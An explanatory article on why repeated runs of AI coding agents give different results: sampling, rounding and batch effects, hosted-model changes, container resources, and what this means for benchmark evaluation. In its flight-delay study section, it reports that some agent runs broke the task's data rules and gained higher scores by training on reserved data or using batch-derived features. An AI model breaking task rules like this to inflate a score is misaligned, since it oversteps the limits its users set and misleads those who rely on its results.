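# Run-to-run variance in coding agents and what it means for evaluation

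## What can differ between two runs of the same coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with a program that lets it open files, run commands, edit code and check the effect. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and build features, and researchers rank them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Given the same task twice under the same settings, an agent often takes different steps and writes different code, and sometimes it solves the task once and fails it once. This is called run-to-run variance. Most published scores still come from a single attempt at each task, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus observed in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

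### The agent and its loop

The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model. It sets the prompt, supplies the tools, manages how much earlier text the model receives, and applies a stopping rule. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a rise in Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. An agent with a new scaffold is a different agent, so a score change caused by the scaffold is not run-to-run variance.

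*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works, and most coding agents follow the same pattern. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model responds without a tool call. The accumulated text is called the context, and the most a model can handle is its context window. When a session approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

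A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and a benchmark run is one attempt at every task in the set. The full record of a run is its trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues define it as the initial prompt and everything that the model and the tools add to it, in order. Step by step, the context grows by the rule

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k$$

where $C_k$ is the context at step $k$, $G_k$ the model's output at that step, $R_k$ the result that comes back from the tools, and $\oplus$ means "followed by". The trajectory is what has accumulated after the last step. Each $G_k$ depends on the whole of $C_k$, so a small difference at step 2 is still part of the input at step 40.

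### How tests turn a run into a pass or a fail

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks, each built from a real issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests. When the agent stops, the evaluation software runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already passed on the old code and should still pass, which shows whether the edit broke something else. The run counts as a success only if both groups pass. In one task, the function `kernS` in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the new test checks that the function returns that expression.

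Most of the tasks are small. By Brand and Denain's count, 39% would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and the human fixes in that group change five lines on average. The set-up can also be simple. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a loop with a command line and two editing tools. After every turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens (units of text) it has left, and it forces a submission once the model exceeds the limit.

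The tests don't always grade a fix correctly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found material faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Two runs can therefore both fix the bug and get different grades because they chose different names. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these faults and partly because some of the solutions were in models' training data. The benchmark is now a poor way to rank the newest models, but it still matters for run-to-run variance because Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on it.

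### Where chance enters

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for Anthropic's Claude models a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it, and starts again. This is sampling. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is:

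$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG* course gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, their chances are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Halving the temperature widens the gaps between the scores and changes the chances to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, while doubling it to 2 gives 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The order of the candidates stays the same at every temperature. Even a small chance of picking a less likely token adds up over a long text. If each draw had a 99.9% chance of picking the most likely token, a run would have only a 37% chance of picking it 1,000 times in a row.

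The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token. Runs can still differ in practice because the computation that produces the scores can vary.

A seed is the starting number for the generator that supplies the random draws. The same seed with the same probabilities yields the same tokens if the sampling software uses the seed. Recording a seed in a results file doesn't guarantee that the software used it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) assigns seed numbers to its repeated runs but states that they were only labels, which no code read.

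Users of the newest models often cannot set the temperature. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Other settings have become more prominent, and a fair repetition has to hold them fixed too. One is "effort", which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify effort runs at medium on that model but ran at high on Claude Opus 5.

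For a given agent, task and group of settings, let the success probability $p$ be the chance that one run solves the task. It might be 0.9 for one task and 0.5 for another. We can't observe $p$ directly, only whether each run passes or fails. As Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, "one run is one draw". A single pass is compatible with both $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$. Seven passes in ten runs suggest that $p$ is near 0.7, though it could still be well above or below that.

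This description assumes that runs are independent, with no files or notes carried over from one to the next, and that $p$ stays constant throughout. The second assumption is hard to guarantee when someone else hosts the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names but could not control which build of a model the provider served, so they describe their results as variation in the whole deployed system.

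### Five levels of difference

Two runs of the same agent can differ in several ways. Suppose a shop's code has a function `parse_price` that turns text such as "1,200" into a number. It crashes on empty text. According to the issue, it should return `None` (Python's "no value") instead. The hidden tests check that empty text gives `None` and that "1,200" and "0" still give 1200 and 0. Three hypothetical runs of one agent might go as follows.

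| Level | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | begins with a short plan | begins with a guess at the cause | begins with A's plan in other words |
| Trajectory | opens the file, edits it, runs the tests; 12 steps | reproduces the crash, searches for every use of the function, edits, tests; 31 steps | opens the file, edits it, tries only the empty text; 14 steps |
| Final code | returns `None` at once if the text is empty | attempts the conversion and returns `None` on any error | turns empty text into 0, then returns `None` whenever the result is 0 |
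| Pass or fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Cost, in input tokens | 78,000 | 496,000 | 105,000 |

Runs A and B write different code and both pass. Run C also fixes the reported crash, but its patch now returns `None` for a price of "0" and therefore fails a PASS_TO_PASS test.

A difference at one level doesn't always lead to a difference at the next. Two runs can phrase their plans differently and issue the same commands, or search the code in a different order and arrive at the same edit. If two runs get different grades, their code normally differs too, unless the tests are unstable. Jarmak points out that a fixed set of tests can give many different trajectories the same score, so steady scores show that the scorer is stable, not that the agent is deterministic. For example, given the text "abc", run A's version still stops with an error, while run B's silently returns no price. No test covers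 this case, so both runs get the same grade, even though the difference might matter a great deal to the shop.

A finer measure than pass or fail can reveal such differences. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve the training code of a model that predicts flight delays, and scored each delivered program on a million flights that the agents never received. The score was the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. Re-running a delivered file from scratch changed its score by at most about 0.0002 in the cases they checked, whereas scores from separate agent runs differed by 0.01 or more. Nearly all of the variation between runs therefore came from the code the agents had written rather than from the scoring.

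Cost varies even between runs that succeed. Anthropic suggests tracking the number of turns, tool calls and tokens alongside the grade. The scaffold resends the whole history at every step, so input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as Epoch AI also notes. The figures in the table assume that each step adds 1,000 tokens, so a run of $n$ steps processes $1{,}000 \times n(n+1)/2$ input tokens in total. Run B takes about two and a half times as many steps as run A and processes more than six times the input. Providers offset some of this growth by caching, which reuses earlier computation when the beginning of the prompt has not changed.

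### Ten runs in three numbers

If an agent attempts a benchmark of 100 tasks ten times and solves 61, 59, 63, 60, 64, 61, 59, 62, 58 and 63 of them, its mean score is 61. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from that mean. Here the squared distances from the mean add up to 36. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of runs, gives 4, and the square root of that is 2 tasks, or 2 percentage points. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean itself. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.63 points. More runs shrink the standard error, and forty would halve it, but the standard deviation would stay roughly the same because repeating the runs doesn't make the agent more consistent.

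A standard deviation computed from very few runs is a rough estimate. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make a series of changes to web applications, reports standard deviations over three runs and warns that they are coarse. It also uses the population formula, which divides by the number of runs rather than by that number minus one. For three runs, the result is about 18% smaller than the sample formula would give, enough to matter when comparing error bars between papers.

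### Hard tasks and unstable tasks

An average score mixes differences in difficulty between tasks with differences in outcome between runs of the same task. For example, two agents could each average 50 out of 100, where the first always solves the same 50 tasks and the second solves each task with probability $p = 0.5$. They could not be distinguished by a single benchmark run. Over repeated runs, the first agent would score exactly 50 every time, while the second agent's score would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points.

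Real agents fall in between. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation that also reviews trajectories, ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other sixteen gave mixed results. Some of the fifteen may still fail occasionally, because a task with a $p = 0.9$ chance of passing each run passes all five runs 59% of the time.

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from execution, while more tasks reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other work. Jarmak stresses that one does not substitute for the other. The standard error of 0.63 in the ten-run example applies only to those 100 tasks. Similarly, the three runs in *EvoWeb* don't show how much its results depend on the choice of its 32 applications.

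### Noise, diversity or risk

In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores from single benchmark runs of the same agent spanned 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. How much this spread matters depends on how the runs are used. For a researcher comparing two agents, it is noise to average out. A developer who can launch ten attempts and has good tests to choose among them may welcome the diversity, since only one attempt has to succeed. For someone who runs the agent once and accepts the result, the spread is a risk. The metric pass@k (at least one of $k$ runs succeeds) quantifies the developer's case, and pass^k (all $k$ runs succeed) quantifies the single-run case.

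A safety evaluator can be in any of these positions, and rare events are also harder to catch. If an agent wrongly deletes files in one run out of a hundred, a single run has a 99% chance of not showing it.

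## How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues collected their 60,000 trajectories to find out how reliable the score from a single benchmark run is. They ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, combining three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. The researchers wrote the first scaffold, nano-agent, themselves and kept it minimal. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. Each model ran at the temperature its developers recommend and again at 0. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved ± the standard deviation over the ten runs.

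| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The median standard deviation is 1.5 points, or seven to eight tasks out of 500. The spans of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier are the gaps between the best and worst of ten runs. For example, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0 solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best, a difference of 18 tasks under identical settings. The range tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations and three draws about 1.7, so a team that ran the same agents three times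 would report a range roughly half as wide. Variance of this size can account for a claimed improvement of 2 points, but not for the difference of nearly 29 points between Devstral-2's two scaffolds.

Ten runs at temperature 0 diverged a little later than runs at the recommended temperature, but they still ended differently. The standard deviation was higher at 0 in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. The increases may be chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter, but there is no sign of a decrease. The score of DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Setting the temperature to 0 may therefore weaken the agent without making its results more repeatable.

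Total scores also vary less between runs than results on individual tasks do. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, the average run solved 34.4% of the tasks (pass@1). The chance that at least one of five runs solves a task (pass@5) was 52.9%, and the chance that all five do (pass^5) was 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks that would be solved in some of the five runs but not all. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was stronger and more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but 27.1% of the tasks would still have mixed results.

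Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained the most from retries, scoring 24.9 points higher on pass@5 than on pass@1. The paper's introduction gives this figure as the largest gap between the best and worst case. This must be a mistake, because the gap between DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

More than a third of the tasks can change their result while the total moves by only 1.5 points, because lucky passes on some tasks tend to cancel unlucky failures on others. If all 500 tasks had the same 34.4% chance of success, the total would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed figure is lower because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails many others.

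Both scaffolds keep each run's whole history in the context, so the figures leave out any variation that arises when a scaffold shortens the history, as Codex does in long sessions.

### One task, 52 runs per pairing

Someone with a single job for an agent gets no such cancellation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied that situation with 584 runs on their flight-delay task. The agent receives a working script that trains a model with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. The model uses eight facts about a US flight, such as carrier, route and departure time, to predict whether it will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent may rewrite the script and run 40 experiments. The training data are 100,000 flights from 2005, and the agent can check its progress against the outcomes of another 100,000 flights from 2006. Its final version of the script is scored on a million hidden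 flights, also from 2006.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of late flights that the model correctly flags against the share of punctual flights it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance described earlier, that the model rates a late flight as riskier than a punctual one. If the model gives two late flights risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three punctual flights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and has an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The starting script scores 0.7148, and an improvement of 0.01 means one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred.

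The researchers first ran six agents with a range of models, usually three times per pairing, for a total of 116 runs. In the main round, they ran three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), 52 times per pairing. In a third round of 156 runs, they ran the same three agents with a larger model, GLM-5.3.

In the main round, excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the six pairings of agent and model had mean AUCs from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a range of 0.0095. The agent pi had both the lowest mean, with GLM-5.3 Flash, and the highest, with DeepSeek. Results varied more between repeated runs of the same pairing than between the pairings' means. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, about three times the standard deviation of the six means, which was about 0.0036.

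With only a few runs, the worse agent therefore often looks better. For pairs of agents on the same model, the researchers compared the average scores from every possible draw of three runs per agent. The agent with the lower overall mean came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the draws, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reliably telling such agents apart would take tens of runs of each, or more than a hundred.

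The change of model was easier to detect. GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091 on average, more than seven standard errors from zero. Yet a team that ran each model once would have preferred Flash, the smaller model, 28% of the time, because the gain was slightly less than one run-to-run standard deviation. Costs also varied between runs. In the first round, three runs of Hermes on one model came to $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices.

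Ten of the 312 runs in the main round broke the task's data rules. Five trained on the 2006 flights that the rules reserve for checking progress. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights awaiting a prediction, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. The ten runs include the seven highest scores in the round. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changes the spread between the pairings. None of the ten had access to the hidden flights, and the extra training data came from the same year as the test, so it may have produced a real, though forbidden, improvement. The researchers found the violations by checking every delivered program for two specific patterns and reading each match, so they could have missed other kinds of violation.

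Anyone who picks the run with the highest score is therefore likely to pick one that broke the rules. Once those runs are excluded, repeated attempts improve the result. Choosing the best of three attempts by their score on the flights reserved for checking raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt, and choosing the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076. With three attempts, GLM-5.3 Flash reached a median of 0.7473, close to the 0.7482 from a single attempt with GLM-5.3, which costs about fifteen times as much per run at list prices.

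Much of the improvement was specific to the 2006 flights. On a million flights from 2007, the delivered programs' average gain over the starting script was 0.0092, about a third of the 0.0280 gained on the 2006 flights. Of the 446 programs that had followed the rules, 33 scored below the starting script on the 2007 flights, while none had on the 2006 flights. The standard deviation within a pairing shrank to 0.0060, the spread between pairings to 0.0021, and the advantage of the best of three to 0.0022. A run's rank within its pairing on the 2006 data correlated only weakly (0.38) with its rank on the 2007 data, so part of the difference between good and bad runs was how well their programs fit one year's flights.

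These sizes come from a single task, and a spread of 0.0107 AUC cannot be converted into points on SWE-bench Verified. The AUC figure is for the quality of one delivered program, whereas the SWE-bench figure is for a total over 500 tasks and would be smaller on a larger benchmark of similar tasks.

### Which tasks change their result

Most of a benchmark's run-to-run variation comes from some of its tasks. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an agent with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 eight times on 128 coding tasks. The agent failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so all of the observed variation came from the other 35.

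*AgentLens* also attributes its variation to "a small set of unstable points", but that set contains 16 of the benchmark's 32 test points. This is largely because the developers deliberately chose a model, GLM-5.1, that was strong enough to complete many scenarios but inconsistent enough to expose variance. Their overall quality index, which combines test results with a judge model's ratings, still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100.

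Repeated runs differed much less in a test outside coding. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks in desktop software, five times each. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six. On each of the other two, it succeeded in four of the five runs.

| Agent and tasks | Runs | Always solved | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gemma 4, 128 coding tasks (Nguyen) | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
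| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, 500 coding tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, 500 coding tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding test points (*AgentLens*) | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks (*cua-speedrun*) | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |

Unstable tasks are usually a minority, but their share ranges from 4% to 50%. It is small when most tasks are far too hard or far too easy for the agent, and large when many are near the limit of its ability. The measured share also rises with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for a task's result to change. The 27% in the first row comes from eight runs and would be lower with five.

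The same problem affects the comparison with *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026), which ran each agent twice. Its benchmark has 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, which the agent must complete in order. If the agent fails a task, it gets one more try, and a second failure ends the project. At temperature 0, first-attempt results differed between the two runs on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for MiniMax M2.7 and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for GLM-5. These rates are not directly comparable with the 50% in *AgentLens*, because five runs reveal much more disagreement than two. Two runs picked at random from the five in *AgentLens* disagree on about 26% of the points on average. Comparing that figure with 11.5% is fairer, and it reduces the gap from a factor of four to a little over two.

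Even the 11.5% doesn't measure noise alone. In one run of each pair, the agent could receive extra feedback after a failed first attempt. Yang and colleagues count every difference in first attempts as noise, reasoning that the feedback comes too late to affect them. But when feedback helps the agent solve one task, the agent can go on to later tasks that the other run may never attempt. Early stops also lower the rate, because a task that neither run reaches counts as a failure in both. The projects for which the researchers turned off the feedback are a better control, and their results also varied widely between runs. In one, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% to zero.

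How much results vary between runs depends on the model and scaffold as well as the task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which repeats the same 50 agent tasks with several models, results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports three runs of each of nine configurations on 65 tasks. A GLM model had both the lowest standard deviation between runs, 1.0 points with the Claude Code scaffold, and the highest, 5.9 points with OpenCode.

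### Repeated runs of newer models

Models from late 2026 still vary from run to run, although some have very steady total scores. *EvoWeb* repeated its evaluation three times for seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main score, the Grade, runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much of a web application works over ten successive requests and counts early failures more heavily than late ones. Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade, 0.694, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.028.

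The three GPT 5.6 models belong to one generation, but their standard deviations were 0.007, 0.032 and 0.043, lowest for the strongest model and highest for the weakest. Steadiness may therefore depend on a model's capability rather than on how new it is. The differences may also be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, two equally variable models with three runs each will show at least a sevenfold difference in standard deviation about 4% of the time. The probability is higher when the two are picked as the extremes of seven models.

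A model's benchmark score can also be stable while its results on individual tasks vary widely. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) runs each agent five times on each software engineering task and awards partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable benchmark score of all the models, at ±0.4 points, but the least stable results on individual tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. That average was 13.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra earned full credit at similar rates, in 26.6% and 23.4% of runs, but Astra's full-credit runs were concentrated on fewer tasks. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and at least once on 36, while Opus 5.5 did so in all five runs on 9 tasks and at least once on 47.

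The same model's results can vary little between runs on one benchmark and a lot on another. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents make four attempts at each of 69 long tasks in which they keep building on their own code. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the first, times four.

| Model | Solved at least once, % of tasks | Solved, % of runs | Average successes in four runs, on tasks solved at least once |
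|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.6 | 17.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.9 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.5 | 10.1 | 1.5 |

Here Fable 5.1 is steadier than Opus 5.5, the reverse of the order in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. The two results are compatible because one benchmark counts only complete solutions, while the other also registers changes in partial credit, say from 40% to 70%. Together they show that consistency is not a fixed property of a model that a single benchmark could measure.

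Rankings can stay the same despite considerable variation between runs if the gaps between models are wide enough. *GameAnything* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build the same 40 games three times. Across the two runs that used the same version of the scaffold, the standard deviation per task averaged 7.6 points. Sonnet 5.5 still ranked second in all three runs, though its margin over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed considerably.

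Published results for Claude Fable 5.2 don't always show how much its runs differ, even when a benchmark repeats each task. *sudo L7* (2026) gives each agent three attempts at each of 60 tasks, and Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts. The leaderboard publishes one pass rate per model and no results for individual tasks, so a reader can't tell whether Fable 5.2 reliably solves about half of the tasks or solves most of them about half of the time.

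## Why identical runs give different results

Two runs with the same agent, task and settings can give different results because of the model's random sampling, the arithmetic used to compute its token probabilities, the provider's servers, the machine the agent works on, or the grading. Above temperature 0, sampling is the most obvious cause.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon two runs of the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token after the prompt at temperature 1.0, and at token 56 at temperature 0, where there are no random draws. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Scores also varied at temperature 0, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. Other causes can make runs differ within a few dozen tokens, usually before the agent has executed its first command.

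### Rounding and server load

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the result. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

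In the first sum, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to change the stored digits of the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 is kept.

A model performs billions of additions for each token, and on a shared server their order depends on how many other people are using it:

1. The server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. Heavy traffic makes the batch larger.
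2. The programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers. If the batch contains only that row, two processing units share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds from left to right.
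3. Rounding then gives different sums. Suppose the row is 1000, 4, 4, 4 and the computer keeps three significant digits. The first method gives 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. The second gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and the same happens at the next two additions. The exact sum is 1012.
4. The differences carry through to the scores of the candidate tokens. Usually the same token still has the highest score, but if two are nearly tied, their order can flip.
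5. The chosen token joins the context, and from then on the model computes its scores from a different text.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports a case in which the most likely next word differed between two answers to the same question at temperature 0. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model continued with "have".

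A single rounding step could explain a change of several percentage points. The model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that can store values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the two scores were in that range, one step would change the ratio of the probabilities by a factor of $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$, which matches the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever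 the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

### Why racing threads are mostly not to blame

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the computation that generates text typically contains no atomic adds, the instructions some GPU operations use to add results from parallel threads in whatever order they finish. That varying order is therefore usually not why identical runs differ, though it is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time, even though thousands of threads run at once.

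The server as a whole is therefore deterministic. If the same requests arrived together again, it would produce the same outputs. A user can't arrange that, because the batch also depends on other users' requests, which change from moment to moment. The same effect occurs on processors other than GPUs.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage as an example of the mistaken explanation, and the same passage appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. The paper's measurements don't depend on that explanation, because Yuan and colleagues compared 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all of which can change the order of additions without any race between threads.

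On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points (slightly less than three problems) across the 12 set-ups with BF16. With FP32, a 32-bit format with far smaller rounding errors, accuracy didn't vary. On a set of easy coding problems, the standard deviation was 1.67 points with BF16 and 0.37 with FP32. On a larger mathematics benchmark, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged between set-ups with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

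FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but computes in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

Rounding matters less when many sampled answers are averaged. At temperature 0.7, with 64 attempts per AIME problem, average scores varied across set-ups with a standard deviation below 0.9 points in every number format. For one model, the standard deviation was higher with FP32 than with BF16, which suggests that much of the remaining variation came from random sampling.

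A fixed seed doesn't remove the effect of rounding either. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "know" if the number is below that word's probability. If rounding makes the probability 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, the same draw of 0.48 selects "know" in the first run and the next candidate in the second.

### Hosted models that change unseen

Developers who use a model through a provider's API can't see the batch size and usually don't know the hardware or software version, all of which can affect the output. A provider may send successive requests to different machines or install a new build under the same model name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had this problem with their flight-delay task.

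Unlike ordinary run-to-run variance, a new build can change the success probability $p$ itself. If the provider switches builds after ten of twenty runs, the two halves come from different agents, and the standard deviation across all twenty mixes the difference between builds with the variation within each.

Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that repeated runs of hosted models at supposedly deterministic settings differed by up to 70% in task score. That figure compares the best and worst outcomes available across the runs, so a typical difference would be much smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 through Mistral's hosted interface and two other models on their own servers, and hosting had no obvious effect on variance. At temperature 0, the hosted model's standard deviations fell within the range of the other two models'. The comparison is weak because the models also differ,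 but it shows that running a model on one's own server isn't enough to make its results repeatable.

### Time, memory and network

An agent's results also depend on the machine where it runs commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each task specifies recommended processing power and memory. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments where agents work.

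The cause was the way the company enforced the recommendations. A container has a guaranteed allocation and a limit above which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so even a momentary peak in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary excess. Anthropic then tested six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. These are the results for three of them:

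| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified (1x) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much (3x) | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent must also have been solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. It could now install large libraries or run memory-intensive test suites. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a strict limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models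 write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

This 6-point gap is a systematic effect. If an agent's true success rate is 60% under a resource limit and 66% without it, a hundred benchmark runs under each condition will show the same gap with very small error bars. More runs only reduce random variation, such as when a brief memory peak ends one run but not another. To remove the systematic effect, evaluators have to give every agent the same resources and report what they were.

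Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resource allocation and the shutdown limit separately, far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ by more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. The effect of extra resources depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

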